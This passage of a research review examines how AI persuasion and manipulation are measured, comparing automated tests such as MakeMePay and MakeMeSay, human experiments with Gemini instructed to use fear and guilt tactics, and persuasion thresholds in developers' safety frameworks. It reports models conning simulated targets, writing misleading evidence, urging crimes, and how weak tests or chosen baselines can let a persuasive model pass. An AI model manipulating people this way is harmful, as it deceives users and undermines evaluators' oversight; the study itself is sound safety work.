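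The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

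All these forecasts are also about paid research participants. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, but that campaigns would struggle to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives such real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI persuasion in the broad sense is still below the level of a typical professional.

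Linch also points out that measurements lag behind releases, so it is hard to know how persuasive even three-month-old models are. A forecast based on older models can fill that gap as long as progress is gradual. It would fail for a model that was suddenly much more persuasive than its predecessors, because it relies on the new model resembling the old ones.

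## Does the result of one persuasion test predict the result of another?

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated tests, in which a language model tries to persuade another model or a model scores its writing. Such a test may fail to predict how the model will do on other persuasion tests, or how much it will persuade people. Either failure can happen without the other. Tests could agree perfectly because they all reward something that works only on language models, and a test that disagrees with the rest could be the one that correctly predicts the effect on people.

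### Two games between language models

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are well-known automated persuasion tests. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist. GPT-4o plays the target, who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and reports how often the target pays and what share of the money the con artist gets. In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get the other model to say it. It wins only if the other model says the word first and can't guess the codeword afterwards.

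In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, a safety report on that model, GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of MakeMePay conversations, more than any other model. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, got the most money, 21% of the total. GPT-4.5 had developed a strategy of asking for only $2 or $3. Which model did better at MakeMePay therefore depends on whether success is measured by how often it was paid or by how much money it got. Deep research's lead in money did not carry over to MakeMeSay, another persuasion test, where GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research won only 24%, less than GPT-4o.

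OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports results from these two games and from two tests with human raters. In one rater test, people scored o1's replies to Change My View posts above a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80% to 90% of the time. In the other rater test, people compared short political messages, and a version of o1 without the final safety measures beat GPT-4o in 47.1% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. But in MakeMeSay, the o1 models did clearly better than GPT-4o.

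The safety measures also affected the tests differently. With the measures in place, o1 refused to write the political messages, but the target in MakeMePay paid it slightly more often (27% of the time, compared with 24% without them).

### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, made a much larger comparison by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from a small Llama with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the target of the persuasion in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

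The last four tests in the table require manipulation. The final column shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matches their general capability, which the researchers measured with standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Change in the persuadee's stated support | 0.90 |
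| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | How often a judge prefers it to GPT-4's justification | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
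| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Average number of dollars | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the persuadee then gives that answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | How far the other debaters move towards it | Not reported |

On average, a model's rank on one persuasion test only weakly predicts its rank on another. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests gave reliable results, and the average rank correlation between two of these was 0.25. If the scores follow bell curves, two tests with that correlation agree on which of two models is more persuasive about 58% of the time. The most similar pair of tests correlated at 0.73.

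The little agreement between tests comes mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five frontier models, which they accessed through the developers' services. Most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom, but that doesn't help a developer about to release a frontier model, who already knows it will beat a model with 3 billion parameters.

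Some of this drop is unsurprising, because models of similar ability are harder to rank. Five models are also too few to prove that the tests are unrelated at the frontier, but there is no sign that the tests agree there.

### Why noise isn't the explanation

Noisy tests will disagree even if they measure the same thing, so Dementaviciute and colleagues measured each test's reliability by splitting its items in half. For the eight reliable tests, it was between 0.82 and 0.99. The highest correlation that two tests can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so even for the two least reliable of the eight, it is

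√(0.82 × 0.90) ≈ 0.86.

The actual average is far lower, at 0.25. Correcting it for noise, with deliberately pessimistic estimates of reliability, raises it only to 0.29. Mislead Debate fell short with a reliability of 0.74, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. Including it would lower the average to 0.24.

### A low score can mean that a model wouldn't try

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, as if the model had tried and persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. When the researchers excluded refusals, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and almost all of the rise came from these two games.

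Models can also decline without refusing outright. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. The combined rate of refusals and corrections ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81).

The ranking changed a great deal when Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. On that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. In general, the models that declined most often seemed to persuade best when they complied.

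The ordinary score hides this. Suppose a paragraph correcting a false claim never persuades anyone to believe the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol supported the claim in about 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, so it would score 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined only 12% of the time and succeeded in 63% of its attempts would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%, despite being less persuasive when it tried.

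Scoring only the genuine attempts also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. Much of its disagreement with them therefore came from differences in models' willingness to attempt the task rather than in their ability to persuade.

However, the 91% figure may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is compared with the other models. If it supported the false claims that were easiest to believe and corrected the absurd ones, its attempts were more likely to succeed than those of a model that supported every claim. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model defended.

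### How capability makes tests agree

General capability can make two tests agree even if they have nothing else in common. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.63 with capability. The formula for a partial correlation removes the part of their agreement that capability accounts for:

(0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.63²)) ≈ −0.02.

Controlling for model capability eliminates the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, so if we already know how capable a model is, its rank on the first test doesn't help predict its rank on the second. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat instead rises from −0.11 to 0.39, because more capable models decline the False Claim task more often. Across all 28 pairs of reliable tests, controlling for capability lowers the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

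The shared part may still have been partly about persuasion, because a model that knows more and follows instructions better may be more persuasive for those reasons. In that case, removing capability also removes some real persuasive ability.

The kind of task seems to matter too. The five tests without a manipulative goal correlated with one another at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulative tests correlated at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five non-manipulative tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. This pattern could arise if models differ in which manipulative tasks they will carry out. But the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

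### How far to trust the comparison

GPT-4.1-mini was the only persuadee in the main results, and a different one might have responded to different arguments. The researchers reran parts of two tests with a Claude model as the persuadee, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests the choice of persuadee matters, but much less than the choice of test. Using the same persuadee throughout should also make the tests agree more, unless that persuadee is so easy to persuade that all the strong models get similar scores.

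The personality of the person being persuaded can matter more. Reduce Meat tested models on two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the two resulting model rankings had a correlation of −0.30. The test's overall score was reliable, but it averaged two quite different results.

The researchers also had to modify the tests to run them in one setup, so the results may not hold for the original versions. In Mislead Debate, they limited the length of each message. When they removed the limit, the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one.

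Fifteen models is also a small sample. The 95% interval for the average correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the results of different tests may be unrelated or moderately correlated. Even a correlation of 0.50 would be too low for one test to replace another.

### Can willingness be predicted?

If a low score can reflect unwillingness, it helps to measure willingness separately. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which does this. It instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and another model judges whether each message tries to do so. The score doesn't depend on whether the user changes their mind. The 600 statements range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence.

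Ignoring whether persuasion succeeds is practical because nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot persuades real people to join a terrorist group, and an argument that fails on one simulated user might still work on someone more vulnerable. But the test can't show which of two models that are equally willing to persuade is the more dangerous persuader.

It did show that testing only whether a model refuses direct requests can mislead a developer. Models that always refused to help with a crime directly often tried to persuade someone else to commit one.

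Willingness to attempt persuasion also varies from model to model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it in almost every case, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 35% of the time. The amount of reasoning before each reply could matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero either way.

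In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether a model that manipulates in one situation also does so in others. They placed six models in simulated situations such as selling a faulty product, bargaining over tokens and contributing to a shared fund. Most of the scores measure how much a model misleads or exploits others, not whether it changes their minds. An exception is a debate in which the model argues for a falsehood and is scored on how far AI jurors move towards it.

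Across the first five situations, the average rank correlation was 0.055, which means that the more manipulative of two models in one situation was also the more manipulative in another about 52% of the time. The model that manipulated most in the debate did so least when selling. With only six models, the correlation between any two situations has a standard error of about 0.45, so individual results like this one are weak evidence. The average of the ten correlations is better evidence, and it shows no sign that some models are generally more manipulative than others.

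Zaman and colleagues had more success predicting what makes models manipulate. When manipulating meant distorting facts, how much a model manipulated depended mostly on how much it needed to manipulate to succeed. When it meant taking exploitative actions or misstating intentions, the amount of manipulation depended more on the model's instructions and rewards.

The researchers then wrote down a prediction for a sixth situation, in which a model sorted someone's email while under hidden pressure to bury messages on a certain topic. They predicted that telling the model whether manipulation was acceptable would matter at least twice as much as the difficulty of the task, and it mattered about six times as much. So a pattern across models held in a new situation, although the ranking of models had not carried over from one situation to another among the first five.

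### Does success carry over between subjects with real people?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied this question at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three topics. Depending on the topic, participants considered a public policy or chose between two investment funds or two food supplements.

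Some participants talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, to move them towards one option. Others talked with a version that had the same goal but was not told to manipulate them, and was told not to deceive them. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

In the table, "Strengthened" is the share of people who moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement, among those who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured option. "Flipped" is the share who switched, among those who started out on the other side.

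| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version not told to manipulate strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), an announcement of the results, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

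That is a reasonable warning, but the cards may account for some of the differences. The AI that was told to manipulate strengthened more people's views on health (59%) than on finance (49%). It looks weaker on health because it is compared with the health cards, which presented fictional user reviews and were very effective. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that participants considered the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, so it may really have argued worse there.

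The study also tested only one model, so it shows that a model's effect can be much larger on one subject than on another, but not that the ranking of models changes between subjects. If every model were twice as persuasive about investments as about supplements, a test on investments would still rank the models correctly for supplements. Testing whether the ranking changes would require running the same studies with several models.

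Changes in belief did not reliably predict changes in behaviour either. On finance, 62% of people who talked with the manipulative AI put some of a bonus payment into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. On health, the same AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but about the same share of each group was willing to give up part of their bonus for the supplement (11% with the AI and 10% with the cards).

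The results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these comparisons pooled the people who talked with the AI and the people who read cards. They show that people in some countries changed their answers or spent their bonus more readily, which could happen even if the AI's effect were the same everywhere. To show that the effect differs, researchers would need to compare the AI with the cards within each country, then compare those differences across countries.

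### Does a model that manipulates more also persuade more?

In the policy conversations, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates (its propensity) doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds (its efficacy).

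The instruction to manipulate may still have helped. In all six rows of the table, the AI told to manipulate did better than the one that wasn't, and the difference was statistically significant for strengthening views on finance and flipping views on health. The tactics themselves may not have caused the difference, because the other AI had an added instruction not to deceive people. The researchers also counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more often the AI told to manipulate used them on finance and health, the two subjects with a significant difference.

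People changed their minds less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned some group or raised doubts about institutions and other sources of information. These are correlations, and a model may try guilt mainly on people who are already resisting. But they suggest that a simple count of tactics may combine some that work with others that backfire.

A comparison between two versions of Gemini is also only weak evidence that how often a model manipulates is separate from how effectively it does so. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average. The margins of error were too wide to show whether this was a real increase.

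### Do automated tests predict effects on people?

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the tests with one another, not with changes in people's opinions. But the disagreement between the tests limits how well they could predict effects on people, just as disagreement between forecasters limits how accurate they can be. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *c* with one another, their average correlation with any other ranking of the same models can't be higher than

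√((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*).

If eight tests have an average correlation of 0.25 with each other, their average correlation with any other measure can be at most 0.59. For the five frontier models, where the tests' average correlation with each other was 0.00, the limit is 0.35. So however an experiment on people ranked those five models, the typical test couldn't match that ranking well. One of the eight could still match it almost perfectly, but we can't tell from this comparison which one would.

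There may also be no single correct ranking of models by persuasiveness. The model that is best at defrauding people may not be the best at changing their views on taxes. MakeMePay might predict the first ability and Subjective Opinion the second, in which case both would be good tests even though they rank models differently.

According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, researchers have checked only some automated tests against human results. Agreement was strong for tests that score arguments but mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour. In their own check, the judge in Rationale agreed with people about which justification was more persuasive 77% of the time. But both were judging how persuasive a text seems, which is a poor guide to how far it changes minds.

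People's impressions of who argued more persuasively can conflict with a formal scoring of the same debate. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), 22 human and AI debaters argued under formal rules that determined who had won logically. The nine AI debaters took the top places when people judged persuasiveness, but ranked substantially lower under the formal rules.

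Simulated people can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants in the policy conversations with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when they instructed Gemini to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when they didn't. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. They were also free to prompt the AI more aggressively without real people involved, which may account for some of the increase. The simulation correctly showed that the instruction made manipulation much more common and that fear, guilt and maligning others were the most frequent tactics, but it would have overestimated how often Gemini used manipulative tactics with real people.

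The human experiments that compared several models are slight evidence that the non-manipulative tests are more trustworthy than the manipulative ones. Claude models came first in the American and British experiments on political conversations, and Claude Fable 5.1 did well on most of the non-manipulative tests but badly on the manipulative ones. However, the people in those experiments talked with older versions of Claude, and one developer's results aren't enough to validate a test.

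A proper check would run the automated tests and a human experiment on the same large set of models. With only fifteen models, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant, so an automated test whose true correlation with the effect on people was 0.5 would reach significance only about half the time.

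## What can a safety threshold for persuasion rest on?

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if one of their models becomes capable of causing serious harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve. The frameworks typically use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company adds safeguards or delays the release. A company applying a persuasion threshold has to decide using evidence gathered before release, but the harm would come afterwards, from people using the model in ways the company never tested.

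That makes every such decision partly a forecast. A company can test a model on a few hundred paid volunteers, but it is worried about millions of voters or customers. If it uses simulated people to save money, it also has to assume that real people would respond the same way. And because it can't ethically try to talk anyone into joining a terrorist group, it tests the model on permitted topics such as investments and food supplements, then guesses how persuasive the model would be on harmful ones.

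### What the frameworks and the EU require

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversations about certain high-stakes matters, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale".

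The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the same definition and calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could evade human oversight, but none for manipulation.

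Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level. It considers the risk acceptable if a model stays under this threshold, and experts examine more closely any model that crosses it. The company can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but it must add safeguards such as monitoring and user verification, and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

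OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added its manipulation level. The original framework tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

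A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, reproduces OpenAI's reasons. The company argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and state laws for showing where AI-generated content comes from. It also said that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, a short news summary, the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

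The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a position between the two. It acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

A company that drops persuasion from its own framework must still assess harmful manipulation if it follows the European Union's Code of Practice. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that follows the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It must decide whether each risk is acceptable and, if not, add safeguards until it is.

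### How Google DeepMind has applied its threshold

Google DeepMind has published verdicts on manipulation for several Gemini models. None of the five in the table reached the critical level.

| Model | Date | Basis for the verdict on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Experiment with 610 people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | New evaluation against a non-AI baseline |
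| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | New studies with people |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Inferred from Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first experiment. In it, 421 people in the UK talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Another 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers recorded how much people's ratings changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but its results were well below the alert threshold.

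Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This test covered the dangerous topics that the experiment couldn't, but it measured what the model would write, not whether the text would persuade anyone.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. How large a gain this is in percentage points depends on how many people in the baseline group, who read cards instead of talking with Gemini, changed their minds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 30% of the card readers changed their minds, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 1.54, which means that 61% of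 the people who talked with Gemini changed theirs, a gain of 31 percentage points. If only 5% of the card readers did, the same ratio would mean 16% with Gemini, a gain of 11 points.

It is also imprecise. With groups the size of those in the Gemini 3 Pro experiment, and 30% of card readers changing their minds, a measured ratio of 3.6 would have a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 5.2. Whether that is comfortably safe depends on the alert threshold, which neither the framework nor the model card gives as a number. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's latest version, argues more broadly that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

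The inferred verdicts are forecasts about whole models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) argues that the model was unlikely to reach a critical level because it had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the framework compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company ran extra tests only for cyber attacks, where earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses the same reasoning to apply the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer model.

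These inferences are probably right, since new models from leading developers usually persuade about as well as similar existing ones. But the framework bases such comparisons on factors such as a model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and lighter automated tests are optional. Size does little to predict how persuasive leading models are, and the comparison could miss a change in post-training like the one between the two releases of GPT-4o, which differed by 3.2 points.

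### What would count as a substantial change?

Google DeepMind's definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change in belief, and the choice of baseline can greatly alter the measured effect. On cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants, for example, chatbots were 20.3 points more persuasive than a placebo but only 6.8 points more persuasive than a campaign advert. The chatbots would exceed a 10-point limit if compared with the placebo, but not if compared with the advert.

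The framework partly settles this by defining "additional" harm, in a footnote, as additional to a baseline without generative AI. That is better than comparing each model only with the one before, because small increases can go undetected and still add up. Suppose every new model raises the odds of changing someone's mind by 20%. Even with 421 people per model, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if it were nearly 50% or more. It would usually miss the increase from one model to the next, yet after five models the odds would have risen by a factor of 2.5.

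A baseline for persuasion without generative AI could be adverts, canvassers or con artists as well as flashcards. In Google DeepMind's larger set of studies, the health flashcards worked so well that the AI looked weak by comparison. A company that wanted its model to pass could choose a strong baseline, so for the test to be fair, the testers would need to justify their choice.

Comparing persuaders one conversation at a time also leaves out scale. Suppose canvassers talk to 10,000 people and change the minds of 7% of them, or 700 people. An equally persuasive chatbot has an odds ratio of 1 compared with the canvassers, but if it talks to a million people, it changes 70,000 minds. The definition is about expected harm, which depends on how many people a model reaches, while the experiments measure its effect on those who agreed to talk to it. Campaigns may struggle to get voters to talk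 to a chatbot at all, so a forecast also has to estimate how many people it will reach.

"Systematically" presumably means that the model can do this reliably, not just to a few unusually receptive people. Showing this would require results from several high-stakes subjects, because an effect on investment choices is a poor guide to an effect on health choices. The definition also mentions both beliefs and behavior. A model can change beliefs without changing behavior, as Gemini did with food supplements, and it's unclear whether a model that did so on every subject would meet the definition.

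The phrase "over the course of interactions" also suggests repeated conversations, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro experiment measured people's views before and after one conversation. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. That would reassure a company worried about permanent changes in belief much more than one worried about an election next week.

Repetition could make up for fading. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect survived for a month in the British experiments of 2025. If someone has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the total carries over to the next month, the shift grows towards

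10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

Assuming that the tenth conversation adds as much persuasion as the first probably overestimates the total effect, since people may have little left to change in their views or get tired of the subject. But a chatbot that someone trusts after months of daily use might become more persuasive. An experiment with one conversation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

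### A weak test can pass a persuasive model

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows how little evidence a company may use to dismiss the risk. xAI describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", but the only manipulation test it reports is MakeMeSay, the game in which one language model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. Grok 4.20 had 15 turns to trick a version of xAI's own Grok 3 Mini, and won 8% of its games. The older Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI concluded that because Grok 4.20 did badly on such a simple test, it didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

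This argument is weak because steering a conversation towards a codeword, as MakeMeSay requires, is a different skill from arguing about immigration, and a model can be bad at one and good at the other. A low score would be better evidence if MakeMeSay were an easier version of changing someone's mind, since a model that fails the easier task will probably fail the harder one. Grok 4 seems to have been bad at the game but good at arguing. In August 2025 it raised support for the tuition policy by 18.8 points, compared with 13.5 for the campaign advert. xAI did, however, test Grok 4.20 without its safeguards, so that model's low score is less likely to reflect refusals than the zero Claude Fable 5.1 got in the same game.

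A low score on a weak test should provide little reassurance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that new models' true effects on people average 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, and that a company wants to restrict any model above 12. Before testing, a new model has a 16% chance of exceeding that limit. If it scores one standard deviation below average on an automated test that correlates at 0.8 with the effect on people, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If the correlation is 0.25, which is the average correlation between automated persuasion tests, the chance falls only to 10%.

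Under the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the Code recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. A low score in one game between two language models isn't enough to rule a risk out conclusively.

### Simulated people can get a harmless model restricted

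Using simulated people can easily lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the limit is again 12 points and a model's true effect is 7. If the simulation doubles the effect, as GPT-4 roughly did when forecasting survey experiments, the company will measure 14 and restrict a model that is well below the limit. The company could halve the result to correct for this, but another set of simulations typically exaggerated effects by a factor of 4.9. At that rate, a simulated effect of 14 would mean a real effect of about 3.

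Restrictions can block legitimate uses. A health agency that wants to answer vaccine rumours needs a persuasive model, and a restricted model may refuse to help ordinary users with a debate or a fundraising letter. Frequent false alarms might also lead a company to raise its threshold or drop the category.

Still, exaggerated results do less harm if they lead to a better test and not directly to a restriction. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to carry out cyber attacks in this way. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then tried it on 13 more realistic attacks. It completed none of them, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level. A simulated persuasion test could serve as a similar first stage if a high score led to an experiment with people, since a false alarm would then result in an extra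 experiment and not a restriction.

A low simulated score would be harder to use. If simulations always exaggerated, a simulated effect below the limit would mean the real effect was below it too, but simulated people could also fail to react to something that works on real people. For example, posters on Change My View found new ideas more persuasive than language models did. Checking the simulation against human experiments would show how often it misses such effects.

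### How wide should the safety margin be?

Because every measurement contains error, a company has to decide how to treat a model whose measured effect is close to the limit. One rule would restrict a model only if its measured effect is significantly above the limit, and another would pass it only if the effect is significantly below. The table compares the two rules for an invented limit of 15 points, using a one-sided 5% significance test.

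| Rule | Standard error of the study (pp) | Chance of passing if the true effect is 17 | Chance of passing if the true effect is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict only if significantly above 15 | 1 | 36% | Almost 100% |
| Restrict only if significantly above 15 | 3 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Pass only if significantly below 15 | 1 | Less than 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| Pass only if significantly below 15 | 3 | 1% | 51% |

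If the rule requires proof of danger before a model is restricted, a company can get more of its dangerous models approved by running a worse study. If the rule instead requires proof of safety before a model is approved, a worse study causes more harmless models to be restricted, so the company has a reason to pay for a better one.

Requiring proof of safety means keeping a margin below the limit. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model exactly at the limit, the margin is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the forecast's error. Sampling error is only part of this error, because each step between the test and the situation the company is worried about adds its own. If these errors are independent, their variances add, so the margin has to grow with each step.

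The next table uses error sizes from earlier experiments. A large human experiment has a standard error of about 1 point. The standard deviation of effects across ordinary political issues was 2.3 points. Guessing one leading model's effect from those of others gives an error of around 2 points. In simulations of the climate experiment, the errors in average effects were about 5.5 points with the best prompt.

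| Evidence about the model | Standard deviation of the error (pp) | Margin (pp) | Highest result that passes (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experiment on the topic of concern | 1.0 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Human experiment on a different topic | 2.5 | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| Human experiment on a different topic and a similar model | 3.2 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| Simulation | 5.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The leading models of 2026 moved people by about 12.9 points, so under this limit they would pass only if tested in an experiment on the topic of concern. Almost no model could pass on the basis of a simulation, because even a short AI-written text typically has an effect of 6 or 7 points. The margins may also be too small for the most harmful topics, because the 2.3-point figure comes from ordinary policy issues and nobody knows how much more the effects would differ for, say, recruitment to a violent group.

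The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Google DeepMind calls this a safety buffer, meaning that the alert threshold should be low enough that if a model stays under it, the company can assume no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The two releases of GPT-4o that differed by 3.2 points came out seven months apart, so a company that tests twice a year might add about 3 points to every margin in the table. After a human experiment on a different topic, it would then pass a model only if the effect was below 8 points, instead of 10.9.

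Google DeepMind accepts that more uncertainty should mean more caution. According to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company's decisions include a margin for the limits of its tests, and it adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. It applied this rule to weapons when it initially could not rule out that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, though further analysis showed that it had not.

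Google DeepMind hasn't published the size of its margin for manipulation or how it calculated it. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the company acknowledges that its tests may not reveal everything the model can do, and that people could misuse the model on a large scale. The model's effect in one-to-one conversations was below the alert threshold, but without knowing how far below, outsiders can't tell whether the gap is large enough to allow for these problems.

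The framework also lets Google DeepMind change an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when the original margin was too cautious. But if neither number is public, nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed the threshold because it had a better estimate or because the change was convenient.

### Should companies rely on rules about use instead?

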